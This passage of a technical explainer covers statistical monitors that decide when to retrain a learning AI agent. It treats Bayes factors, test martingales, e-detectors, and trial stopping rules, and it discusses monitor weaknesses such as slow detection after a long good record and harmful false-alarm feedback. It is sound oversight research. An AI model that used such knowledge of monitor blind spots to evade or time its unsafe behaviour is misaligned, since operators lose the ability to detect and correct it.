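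In *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, Thall (2025) gives an example with the same bound as the running example. The doctors accept a toxicity rate of 0.2 and consider 0.4 unacceptable. Each treatment has up to 24 patients, and the first check comes after 8. The trial stops giving a treatment if the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds the bound is above 90%, which happens with at least 4 toxic reactions in 8 patients or 6 in 16. In simulations, this rule stopped a treatment with a toxicity rate of 0.2 in 10% of trials and one with a rate of 0.4 in 70%.

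A 90% probability means posterior odds of 9 to 1. At the first check, the trial has a 5.6% chance of stopping a treatment that is exactly at the limit. A rule that waits for 50 episodes but requires odds of only 1 to 1 has a 56% chance of triggering at its first check for an agent exactly at the limit. The trial's risk of error at the first check is a tenth as large, and it uses less than a sixth of the data.

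The prior also matters. Thall uses Beta(0.2, 0.8), which has a mean of 0.2 and carries only as much weight as data from one patient. With a uniform prior, three toxic reactions in eight patients would have been enough, and the 5.6% would have risen to 20%.

With the higher threshold, the trial misses three in ten treatments with a rate of 0.4. A monitor that kept checking would eventually catch most of these, but it would also keep adding false triggers. Thall recommends choosing the threshold by simulation, so that the rule rarely stops an acceptable treatment and usually stops an unacceptable one. Thall, Simon and Estey had done this for a bone marrow transplant trial. When a doctor considered a 37% chance of stopping too low for a treatment that raised the rate of transplant rejection from 20% to 30%, they reduced the permitted increase from 10 to 5 percentage points, which raised the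 chance of stopping to 68%.

One trial has used a Bayes factor for this purpose. Dunn, Brocklebank and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal*, planned to take 30 patients with a rare kidney disease off the drug and count serious complications. After every five patients, they would compare an expected complication rate of 6% with a higher rate of about 12%. Two complications in the first five patients would stop the trial, as would three in the first 15 or five in all 30. In simulations, the rule wrongly stopped the trial 9.6% of the time when the true rate was 6%, and correctly stopped it 44% of the time at 12% and 98% of the time at 30%. The first check accounts for about a third of the false stops. The trial's oversight committee could also ask for a review before the five-patient minimum if complications appeared, which gives some protection during the wait.

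The method comes from Johnson and Cook's *Bayesian Design of Single-Arm Phase II Clinical Trials with Continuous Monitoring* (2008). Their prior for the higher rate gives almost no weight to values just above the expected rate. An observed rate close to the expected one therefore counts as evidence against the higher rate much sooner than it would with a conventional prior.

Other trials use different minimums. *PIONEER-Panc*, a set of pancreatic cancer trials, checks after every 10 patients. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* starts checking at the third patient. The table shows each rule at its first check, with the chance of stopping there if the true rate is exactly at the limit. It also includes a cell therapy trial that Thall describes.

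| Trial | Limit | Patients at first check | Events needed to stop | Chance of stopping at first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thall, worked example | 20% | 8 | 4 | 5.6% |
| Thall, cell therapy | 30% | 4 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Dunn and colleagues | 6% | 5 | 2 | 3.2% |
| *PIONEER-Panc* | 30% | 10 | 5 | 15% |
| Radiation therapy study | 40% | 3 | 2 | 35% |

The radiation study's rule suspends enrolment rather than ending the trial, which makes its small minimum sample size easier to justify. Similarly, a small minimum makes more sense for a learning agent when a false alarm leads to a pause and a review than when it leads directly to retraining.

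A low limit combined with a uniform prior causes the same trouble in trials as in monitoring. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a multiple sclerosis trial, alerts investigators when there is at least a 90% probability that more than 4% of patients will have serious adverse events. With the uniform prior, that probability is 96% before the first patient, and one event in the first 12 patients would also be enough for an alert. The protocol's table of alerts avoids both problems by starting at two events in 13 patients, a minimum that is not in the written criterion.

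Published error rates can also refer to a single analysis. *The design and statistical aspects of VIETNARMS* describes a hepatitis C trial that stops a treatment after three failures in the first 3 to 7 patients, four in the first 8 to 13, or five in the first 14 to 20. If the true failure rate is 10%, the chance of wrongly stopping is below 5% at any one analysis. With an analysis after every patient, the chance of wrongly stopping by the twentieth would be about 7%.

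A minimum sample size also cannot correct a count that is biased towards failures. Thall, Simon and Estey imagine 40 patients who start treatment together, half of whom will relapse or die within a year. After nine months, about 15 have done so, but nobody has yet reached a year without relapse, so the record shows 15 failures out of 15. The same could happen with several copies of an agent running in parallel, if unsafe episodes end immediately and safe ones continue to the goal. To avoid this bias, the monitor would have to count episodes in the order they started, waiting for each to finish.

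Some trial designs replace a fixed minimum sample size with a gradual rule, which requires stronger evidence to stop early in the trial than later. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* compares several rules for abandoning treatments that seem ineffective. The designs that made it harder to abandon a treatment at first made fewer wrong early stops and had greater power, but they needed more patients on average. In a runtime monitor, a gradual rule could still stop an agent that was unsafe in nearly all of its first ten episodes, while a fixed minimum of 50 episodes would leave it running.

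## Can false triggers be bounded without a minimum sample size?

Yes, a monitor that scores the evidence differently can keep the chance of ever making a false trigger below any limit its operators choose, such as 5%. The limit holds for every agent at or below the tolerated bound λ and requires no minimum number of episodes. However, the monitor takes longer to detect agents that exceed the bound only slightly.

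### A bet that the agent is in violation

The new score is the bankroll of an imaginary gambler who believes that the agent's unsafe rate, p, is above λ. The gambler starts with $1 and bets the whole bankroll on every episode, split between "unsafe" and "safe". The odds would be fair if the rate were exactly λ. With λ = 0.2, a dollar on "unsafe" pays $5 if the episode is unsafe, and a dollar on "safe" pays $1.25 if it is safe.

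Suppose the gambler believes the rate is 0.4 and so puts 40% of the money on "unsafe" and 60% on "safe". An unsafe episode turns $1 into 0.4 × 5 = $2, and a safe one turns it into 0.6 × 1.25 = $0.75. The score therefore doubles after each unsafe episode and loses a quarter of its value after each safe one.

If the gambler believes the rate is q instead of λ, an unsafe episode multiplies the score by q/λ and a safe one multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − λ). After n episodes, the score equals the probability of the whole record at rate q divided by its probability at rate λ.

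The gambler cannot expect to profit from an agent that is within its bound. In the example, the expected multiplier per episode is 2p + 0.75(1 − p), or 0.75 + 1.25p. That is exactly 1 at p = 0.2 and only 0.875 at p = 0.1. For any q above λ, the expected multiplier is

p × q/λ + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − λ).

The expected multiplier rises with p, because an unsafe episode has the larger multiplier. It equals q + (1 − q) = 1 at p = λ, so it is at most 1 for every p up to λ. A score with this property is a test martingale (strictly, a supermartingale when its expected value can fall).

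Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that such a score ever becomes large. If a score starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Like the 1/T limit, this follows from Markov's inequality, because the score still averages at most 1 no matter when the gambler stops.

A monitor that triggers when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering falsely, however often it checks. This limit applies to each safe rate separately, whereas the limit of 1/T on the ordinary Bayes factor applied only to the average over the safe rates.

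### A threshold of 20 in the running example

With λ = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the monitor cannot trigger before the fifth episode, because four unsafe episodes in a row bring the score only to 16. A fifth brings it to 32. An agent exactly at the bound starts with five unsafe episodes in one of every 3,125 runs on average. The score therefore imposes a minimum sample size of five episodes, which is small enough for a dangerous agent to trigger the monitor quickly.

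The next table gives upper limits on the chance that a compliant agent ever sets off the monitor, compared with the ordinary Bayes factor at the same threshold of 20.

| True unsafe rate | Test martingale, q = 0.4 | Bayes factor, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 5% | certain to trigger eventually |

The limits for rates below 0.2 come from applying Ville's inequality to a power of the score. At a rate of 0.1, for example, the score raised to the power 2.48 still has an expected multiplier of 1, so the score has at most a 0.06% chance of ever reaching 20. At a rate of exactly 0.2, the true chance is between 2.5% and 5%, because the doubling that triggers the monitor leaves the score between 20 and 40.

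The expected detection delay can be calculated from the logarithm of the score, which rises by ln 2, or 0.693, after an unsafe episode and falls by 0.288 after a safe one. For an agent with an unsafe rate of 0.4, the average gain is 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288, or about 0.105 per episode. At that rate, the logarithm takes about 29 episodes to reach the threshold of ln 20, or about 3.0. The last doubling can overshoot the threshold by up to 0.693, which adds at most six or seven episodes to the average, so the expected delay is between 29 and 35 episodes.

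About 11 to 14 of those episodes would be unsafe, compared with about 20 before the first check under the rule that waits for 50 episodes. When the rate of unsafe behaviour is 0.9, the test martingale triggers after five or six episodes on average.

The method also works when the bound is very small. If the operators tolerate one unsafe episode in a thousand and set q to 0.01, ten times as high, an unsafe episode multiplies the score by 10 and a safe one reduces it by about 0.9%. One unsafe episode in the first 50 gives a score of 6.4, which is some evidence of a violation but not enough to trigger retraining. With a uniform prior, by contrast, the Bayes factor for the same record was slight evidence against a violation. An agent at ten times the bound would set off the monitor after 213 to 377 episodes on average, of which only two to four would be unsafe.

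### What happens if q is wrong

The limit on false triggers holds for any q above λ, but the detection delay depends heavily on q. The table gives expected delays for λ = 0.2 and a threshold of 20. The break-even rate is the unsafe rate at which the logarithm of the score stops growing on average.

| q | Unsafe / safe multiplier | Break-even rate | Delay at rate 0.3 | Delay at rate 0.4 | Delay at rate 0.9 |
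|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 / 0.94 | 22% | 138–148 | 59–64 | 15–17 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 / 0.875 | 25% | 106–121 | 37–41 | 9–10 |
| 0.4 | 2 / 0.75 | 29% | 456–562 | 29–35 | 5–6 |
| 0.6 | 3 / 0.5 | 39% | may never trigger | 127–174 | 3–4 |

The main problem is agents whose unsafe rates lie between the bound and the break-even rate. With q = 0.4, an agent that is unsafe in 25% of its episodes violates the bound, but the gambler loses more on its safe episodes than it wins on its unsafe ones. The agent has at most a 27% chance of ever triggering the monitor. A lower q narrows this gap but slows the response to very dangerous agents.

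### Averaging over many values of q

Operators who do not know how bad a violation would be can split the first dollar among many gamblers, each with a different q, and add up their bankrolls. The total is an average of test martingales, so it cannot grow on average either. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives the general rule that an average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another. An e-value is a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 when the claim under test is true.

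The averaged score is still a Bayes factor, and only its denominator has changed. The denominator is now the probability of the record at a rate of 0.2, the safe rate that is hardest to tell from a violation, instead of the average probability over all safe rates from 0 to 0.2. In effect, this change moves all the prior weight on compliance to the bound.

With a uniform prior, an unsafe first episode gives a Bayes factor of 6 and a safe one gives 0.44. For an agent at the bound, the expected value is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.44, or about 1.56, so the evidence against this compliant agent grows by 56% on average. The expected value is 1 only for an agent with a rate of 0.1, the average of the safe range. With the new denominator and all rates from 0.2 to 1 weighted equally, the two values are 3 and 0.5, so the expected value for an agent at the bound is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

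Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) pointed out in *Safe Testing* that most Bayes factors are not e-values when the protected hypothesis contains many possible values. But for any prior on the other hypothesis, there is a matching score that is an e-value, usually a Bayes factor with an unusual prior on the protected hypothesis.

For a one-sided limit such as p ≤ λ, that unusual prior is the single point λ. *Supermartingales for One-Sided Tests* (Grünwald and Koolen, 2025) proves that this works with any prior over the higher rates, and for a wide class of data. Independent yes-or-no episodes need only the short calculation above. The one-sided t-test was harder, and some researchers had assumed the result before anyone proved it. The paper also shows that if the rates of violating agents follow the chosen prior, no other score with the same guarantee has a logarithm that grows faster on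 average.

| Unsafe episodes | Bayes factor, uniform prior | Test martingale, q = 0.4 | Test martingale, averaged over q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 3 | 156 | 8 | 39 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| 30 of 100 | 35 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Averaging over values of q lets the score detect unsafe rates between the bound and the break-even rate, which a single q can miss. If an agent is unsafe in a steady 25% of its episodes, the averaged score reaches 20 after roughly 820 episodes. Averaging is somewhat slower when a single q would have been close to the true rate. At a steady 40%, the averaged score needs about 43 episodes to reach 20, compared with 29 for q = 0.4.

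### How much evidence the guarantee costs

After 30 unsafe episodes in 100, both martingales are still well below 20. Operators who planned a single check after 100 episodes, with a 5% risk of a false trigger at the bound, could retrain the agent if at least 28 were unsafe. At the same point, the martingale with q = 0.4 requires 33 and the averaged one requires 34. The martingales require five or six more because they allow operators to check at any time.

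Grünwald and colleagues describe a similar drawback for measurements that follow a bell curve. A conventional test at the 5% level rejects a hypothesis when the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from the expected value, while one of their e-values requires about 2.72 in large samples. Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, list this need for more extreme data as a point in favour of e-values. Whether it is an advantage in runtime monitoring depends on whether a false trigger is worse than several more unsafe episodes.

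### Monitoring the error rate of a deployed model

Researchers had already used this kind of guarantee to decide when to retrain predictive models. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) objected to raising an alarm whenever the incoming data change, because many changes do no harm, so their monitor tracks the error rate. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the error rate that is valid at all times simultaneously, and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The alarm threshold can also be a fixed limit, as it is in a monitor of unsafe episodes.

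In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently harm performance by that much. Shifting them did, although it may look like the mildest of the three distortions to a human.

Another simulation tested repeated checks of an ordinary confidence bound, using tosses of a coin with a 60% chance of heads. The bound had a 10% error rate for a single check. With continuous checking, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%, but it stayed below 10% with a bound based on betting. Dividing the 10% error rate among the checks in advance also controls false alarms, but it made the ordinary bound much looser than the betting one.

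When the data keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average error rate since monitoring began, which can stay low after the current rate rises if early errors were rare. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current rate. It assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the monitor learns the correct answer after each prediction. Its guarantee needs only that the expected loss at each step, given everything that has happened so far, is within the limit, so the data need not be independent. For a monitor of unsafe episodes, p may change between episodes as long as it never exceeds λ.

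In the notation used here, each step multiplies their score by 1 + s(z − λ), where z is the loss (1 for an unsafe episode, 0 for a safe one) and s is the size of the bet. Setting s = 1.25 reproduces the multipliers of 2 and 0.75. They keep s below 1/λ so the score can't become negative, and recalculate s at every step from the average and variance of earlier losses. If that average is within the limit, they set s to 0. The operator therefore doesn't have to choose q, and the guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on past losses.

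They tried the method on three tasks, with a limit of 10% on the error rate and a threshold of 10, which allows a 10% chance of a false alarm:

- A network trained on photographs of objects had to recognise outliers, which were pictures of house numbers. Their share of the stream rose in steps.
- A second network, trained on 11 years of satellite images, gave a set of possible land uses for each image from the following five years. An error was a set without the right answer.
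- A third model predicted the wear of a ship's gas turbine, having learned only from its early, healthy state.

In each task, they monitored many settings of the model's decision cut-off in parallel and repeated the experiment 50 times. The table compares the betting score with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the recent average error passes 10%. Delays are in time steps, with one observation per step.

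| Task | Simple average: delay | Simple average: cut-offs with over 10% false alarms | Betting score: delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers, rising in steps | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images | 137 | 3% | 239 |
| Ship turbine | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting score raised no false alarm at any cut-off in any of the 50 repetitions. It was therefore more conservative than necessary, and it took 1.7 to 4.5 times as long as the simple average to raise an alarm. Another betting score with the same guarantee was slower still, with delays of 833, 329 and 1,077 steps, so the choice of bet affects the delay in practice.

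Timans and colleagues did use a minimum sample size. No method could raise an alarm in the first 100 steps, while the running averages settled. The guarantee does not depend on this wait. In a fourth test, all the images became outliers early on, and the betting score took 91 steps to raise an alarm, probably mostly because of the wait. When ten images arrived at each step and the wait was ten steps, the delay fell to 28 steps.

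### Language models and agents

*E-valuator*, the test that judges an AI agent's work while a task is under way, also builds on a test martingale. After each action, another program scores the work so far. *E-valuator* then uses labelled runs to estimate how much more probable those scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one. Because this ratio is only an estimate, it may grow on average even in a successful run. Ville's threshold of 1/α is then no longer guaranteed to keep the probability of a false alarm at or below α.

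The recommended version therefore sets its threshold from the data. It records the highest score each successful run reached and sets the threshold above nearly all of these scores. It needs at least 59 successful runs to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared both *E-valuator* versions with a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a fixed cut-off. On mathematics problems solved by a weak language model, the version with Ville's threshold exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. The simple monitor and the version with the data-based threshold stayed within their limits. The simple monitor typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The *E-valuator* versions caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later.

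A monitor of unsafe episodes avoids the estimation problem, because its multipliers follow from λ and q, which the operators choose. It also tracks a rate, whereas *E-valuator* and the simple monitor evaluate one run at a time. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) comes closer to monitoring a rate. It describes a betting score, which can be updated after each batch of completed runs, for agents that look up documents and use software tools. As long as the risk stays within its target, the chance of a false alarm is at most a chosen level. An alarm can stop the agent, pass the task to a human or make the agent repeat its search.

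### After a trigger

Like the 1/T limit, Ville's inequality covers only one session, because the score resets to 1 after each retraining. Over R sessions, the expected number of false triggers can be as high as Rα. With α = 5%, that means up to one false trigger on average over twenty sessions.

How quickly sessions accumulate depends on why they end. If the agent always stays within its bound, a second session begins only after a false trigger, a third only after two, and so on. The expected number of false triggers is then at most 0.05 + 0.05² + …, or about 0.053, however long the agent runs. The limit of Rα matters more when an agent repeatedly exceeds its bound, when operators also restart the monitor after every software update, or when they run many agents at once.

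Operators can limit the chance of any false trigger across all sessions by raising the threshold with each session. Podkopaev and Ramdas considered dividing an error allowance among repeated checks in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and operators can divide it among sessions in the same way. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the first threshold would be 33 and the tenth about 3,300. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. With q = 0.4 and an agent that behaves unsafely at that rate, the expected delay would rise from 33–40 episodes in the first session to 77–84 in the tenth.

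A guarantee on false triggers does not limit the harm that each one does. Han and Qu (2026) studied a test martingale that controlled how a forecasting system corrected itself in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*. When the martingale reached 20, the system assumed that its data had changed and adapted more aggressively. On artificial scores in random order, the martingale triggered in at most one of 60 runs. On real data such as weather and traffic records, it triggered in all 135 runs. Ville's inequality would have allowed only about seven if its assumption had held.

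That martingale tested whether the order of the scores was random. This is a stricter condition than p ≤ λ, and real forecasting errors easily violate it, so a monitor of unsafe episodes would not necessarily trigger as often. But the self-correcting system also triggered in all 60 runs on artificial data with no change to detect, apparently because its own adjustments disturbed the scores. A monitor that retrains the agent it watches also creates this kind of feedback loop.

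In the weather data, repeated alarms kept the aggressive adaptation switched on during a difficult stretch. With one forecasting model, the peak error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two models, the system broke down in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the breakdown to the part of the response that partially resets the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. They recommend testing the complete monitor on data with nothing to detect before relying on its guarantee. They also found that none of the available detection methods came with a response that limits the harm from a false alarm.

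## Which assumptions does a learning agent break?

The Bayes factor in the running example assumes that episodes are like independent tosses of one biased coin and that every "safe" or "unsafe" label is correct. But a learning agent's unsafe rate changes as it learns, its episodes can influence one another, and the program that labels them makes mistakes. Each of these problems can cause false triggers or hide a violation, and more data does not always help.

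### An old record can hide a new danger

Suppose that λ = 0.2 and an agent has completed 1,000 episodes, 10% of them unsafe, when a bad update raises its unsafe rate to 40%. After m more episodes, the pooled rate is about (100 + 0.4m)/(1,000 + m), which reaches 20% only when m = 500, after 200 more unsafe episodes. With a uniform prior, the Bayes factor takes about 660 episodes after the update to reach a threshold of 10, because the pooled rate has to exceed 20% by some margin.

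The test martingale with q = 0.4 is slower still. Its logarithm falls by about 0.19 per episode during the 1,000 good episodes, leaving the score near 10⁻⁸². After the jump, the logarithm rises by only 0.105 per episode, so the score takes about 1,840 episodes to reach 20, about 740 of them unsafe. The limit on false triggers still holds, but the monitor is nearly useless for detecting a late change.

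Pooling can also count old failures against an agent that has improved. The reset after retraining clears those failures, but an agent that improves through ordinary learning gets no reset.

### Windows and discounted counts

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which counts only the most recent episodes. With a window of 50 episodes, the expected number of unsafe episodes is 5 before the jump and rises by 0.3 with each new episode after it. It reaches 10, or 20% of the window, after 17 episodes, about 7 of them unsafe.

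A discounted count instead reduces the weight of old episodes gradually. Before each new episode, the monitor multiplies both of its counts by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.98, the total weight of the record never exceeds 50 episodes, and the expected discounted rate passes 20% about 20 episodes after the jump. The monitor needs to store only the two counts, not which episodes were unsafe.

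Forgetting makes false triggers more common, because the monitor also discards evidence that the agent is safe. Suppose a monitor triggers when at least 10 of the last 50 episodes were unsafe, which is when the posterior odds exceed 1. For an agent with an unsafe rate of 0.1, the chance of this in any one window is 2.5%. If the monitor checks once every 50 episodes, it checks 20 separate windows in 1,000 episodes, and the chance of at least one false trigger is 39%. Checking after every episode raises that chance. A monitor with a window will eventually trigger falsely for any agent that is sometimes unsafe, whereas with pooled counts and the same starting point, the chance of ever having a false trigger was about 4%.

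The window length is also hard to choose. A short window detects large jumps quickly but misses small ones. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the best length depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance.

### CUSUM and e-detectors

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps the whole record but limits how much a good past can count against new evidence. In the betting version, whenever the gambler's bankroll falls below $1, someone tops it up to $1 before the next episode. The update is

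new score = multiplier × max(old score, 1),

where the multiplier is 2 for an unsafe episode and 0.75 for a safe one if λ = 0.2 and q = 0.4. However long the agent has behaved well, the score starts its climb from about 1.

The Shiryaev–Roberts method instead adds a new gambler with $1 before every episode and lets all the earlier ones keep playing. The score is the sum of their bankrolls:

new score = multiplier × (old score + 1).

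The gambler who happens to arrive just as the agent's rate jumps has no earlier losses to recover.

Shin and colleagues call scores of this kind e-detectors. An e-detector starts at 0, and while the agent stays within its bound, the score's expected value when the monitor stops is at most the expected number of episodes up to then. The Shiryaev–Roberts score qualifies because one gambler arrives per episode and each gambler's bankroll is worth at most $1 on average. The CUSUM score also qualifies because it never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts score.

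If the monitor triggers when an e-detector reaches a threshold b, the average time to a false trigger is at least b episodes. This is because the e-detector's value is at least b at the trigger, and by definition its expected value there cannot exceed the expected number of episodes. With a threshold of 20, the guarantee is only 20 episodes. For an agent exactly at the bound, the true average is between 20 and 42 episodes for Shiryaev–Roberts and roughly 300 for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when operators have to rely on the general guarantee, because it never triggers later than CUSUM at the same threshold.

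They applied both methods to the wins and losses of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, over eight seasons. They tested whether the team's chance of winning had risen from at most 49% to at least 51%, allowing that chance to vary from game to game before and after the change. They averaged 69 scores, each tuned to a different improvement, and used a threshold of 1,000, which is more games than a team plays in 12 regular seasons. Both methods detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team.

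### Two measures of false triggers

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a test martingale ever causes a false trigger. An e-detector's threshold instead sets a minimum for the average time to a false trigger, called the average run length. This guarantee is weaker because the monitor may still be certain to trigger falsely eventually.

A rule can have a long average run length and still often trigger falsely early on. For example, a rule that triggered after the first episode for half of all safe agents, and after 1,999 episodes for the rest, would have an average run length of 1,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors cannot do this, because with a threshold of b, the chance of a false trigger within the first t episodes is at most t/b. A threshold of 1,000 limits that chance to 5% in the first 50 episodes and 10% in the first 100.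 Ramdas also proves a converse, that any rule whose false-trigger risk stays within this limit, even when the data determine how long monitoring lasts, is equivalent to putting a threshold on some e-detector.

Operators can respond quickly to late changes and still limit the chance of ever triggering falsely. Shin and colleagues suggest giving the gamblers who arrive at successive episodes smaller and smaller stakes that total at most $1. For example, the gambler at episode j could start with 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars. A threshold of 20 then limits the chance of any false trigger to 5%, as with a single gambler. But later gamblers start with less and need larger gains to reach the threshold, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. The average delay is at most about 167 episodes if the rate jumps to 0.4 after 1,000 episodes, and at most about 255 if it jumps after 100,000.

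The table compares the rules for an agent whose unsafe rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.4 after 1,000 episodes. For the window and the Bayes factor, the delay is the time until the expected count reaches the trigger level.

| Rule | Protection against false triggers | Delay after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor, all episodes, threshold 10 | at most 10%, averaged over the safe rates | 660 |
| Test martingale, threshold 20 | at most 5% ever | 1,840 |
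| New gamblers with shrinking stakes, threshold 20 | at most 5% ever | up to 167 |
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 1,000 | at least 1,000 episodes on average | up to 73 |
| Window of 50, posterior odds above 1 | no general limit | 17 |

Detecting a change and deciding what to do about it are separate problems. *DARLING* (2026) describes a learning system that restarts when a change detector fires, and treats false alarms and late detections as separate kinds of failure. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that looks for the latest change, then updates the agent using only data collected after it.

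### A rate that moves but stays within the bound

The unsafe rate can change without causing a problem. An agent whose rate varies between 0.05 and 0.2 always complies with a bound of 0.2, and a test martingale handles it correctly.

As with the betting score of Timans and colleagues, the guarantee requires only that each episode's conditional rate, its chance of being unsafe given everything that happened before it, is at most λ. The expected multiplier is then at most 1 for every episode, whatever the rate was earlier. The same condition is enough for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts scores built from these multipliers.

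The Bayes factor has no such protection, because both of its averages assume that one constant rate produced the whole record.

The 5% limit on the chance of a trigger holds only if the agent's unsafe rate stays within the bound in every episode, not just on average. Suppose a learner explores more boldly for ten episodes, with an unsafe rate of 0.3, and otherwise stays within the bound. The expected multiplier in each of those ten episodes is 1.125, so the limit rises by a factor of 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, to about 16%. Strictly, a trigger during the exploration would be correct, since the unsafe rate was above the bound. Operators who want to allow such periods would have to set a higher bound for them.

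### Episodes that influence one another

A test martingale's limit on false triggers still holds when episodes are dependent, unless the dependence pushes the conditional rate of unsafe behaviour above λ. For example, an agent might become more careful after an unsafe episode, so that its rate falls from 0.15 to 0.05 for a while. Its episodes are dependent, but the limit holds as long as λ is at least 0.15.

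Clusters of unsafe episodes, by contrast, can make the evidence grow even when the agent's overall unsafe rate equals the bound. An agent might run every map twice, with both runs always ending the same way. If one map in five is dangerous, the overall unsafe rate is exactly 0.2, but after an unsafe first run, the second is certain to be unsafe. A dangerous map multiplies the test martingale by 4 and a safe one multiplies it by 0.5625. The expected multiplier per map is therefore 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 1.25, so the evidence grows by 25% per map on average.

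The Bayes factor has a similar problem because it counts each map as two pieces of evidence. On a long record, a threshold of 10 corresponds to an excess of 1.97 standard deviations if the episodes are independent. With paired episodes, the same excess is only 1.39 true standard deviations, and the chance of a false trigger at a single check rises from 2.4% to about 8%. Counting each map once would fix both methods but halve the data.

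### Testing for deteriorating rewards

Dependence is much stronger within an episode than between episodes, and an early method for monitoring trained agents relied on this difference. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to detect a decline in rewards within tens of episodes, or even before an episode had ended. Their monitor therefore uses the reward at every time step rather than a single result per episode.

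The method uses a reference set of episodes, recorded while the agent was working properly, to estimate how much the reward varies at each step and how rewards at different steps are correlated. It then calculates a weighted average of the recent rewards, giving less weight to noisy steps, and raises an alarm if the average is unusually low. If rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the decline more often.

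Greenberg and Mannor set the alarm threshold with a bootstrap, which creates artificial data by drawing repeatedly from real data. They draw whole episodes, because drawing single observations, as ordinary versions do, would destroy the correlations within an episode. They string the episodes together, run the full series of checks on the result and repeat this many times. They then choose the threshold that would raise an alarm in 5% of the artificial series. The threshold therefore accounts for repeated checking and for dependence within an episode.

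They tried the method on three simulated control tasks:

| Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes per test | Checks per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 20 |
| Running cheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Walking humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 10 |

The researchers ran 100 tests in each scenario. When nothing had changed, about 5% of the tests raised a false alarm, even though each cheetah test involved 2,000 checks. When the researchers increased the penalty for movement, their tests always detected the decline, usually within a few episodes. A test on the simple average reward never detected the decline in the pendulum task, even when they tripled the penalty. For the cheetah, 300 reference episodes were enough for reasonable results.

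In a plain-language summary, Greenberg gives two main assumptions, that the episodes are independent and follow the same distribution and that a valid reference set exists. The agent must also stay fixed while the reference set is recorded and during monitoring. A learning agent breaks these conditions, and every retraining makes the reference set obsolete. The 5% limit on false alarms also applies only to a single test of 30 or 50 episodes. If successive tests were independent, an unchanged cheetah would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 episodes. Lower rewards do not necessarily mean more unsafe episodes, so the method cannot replace counting them.

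*The Informational Cost of Agency* (March 2026) looks for a signal within an episode that is faster than reward. It reports that, in 168 trials with disturbed agents, a measure based on individual interactions with the environment had a median delay of 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for reward.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitored agents that were still learning. One agent had to tell another which coloured landmark to approach. Halfway through the 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the colours or the rewarded landmark. Their detectors compared the last 10 values of a signal with earlier values from a window of 25. The table shows averages over three runs in which the reward changed.

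| Signal | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward per episode | 18,424 (detected in one run) | 0 |
| Average of the last 8 episodes | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of that average | 251 | 11 |

Smoothing probably caused most of the 298 alarms, because the test found no changes in the unsmoothed rewards of the same agents. Consecutive averages share seven of their eight episodes, so they drift slowly, and this drift registers as a change in a test that assumes independent values. Some of the early alarms may still reflect real changes as the agents learned.

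### Overlapping scores and a monitor that shares the learner's data

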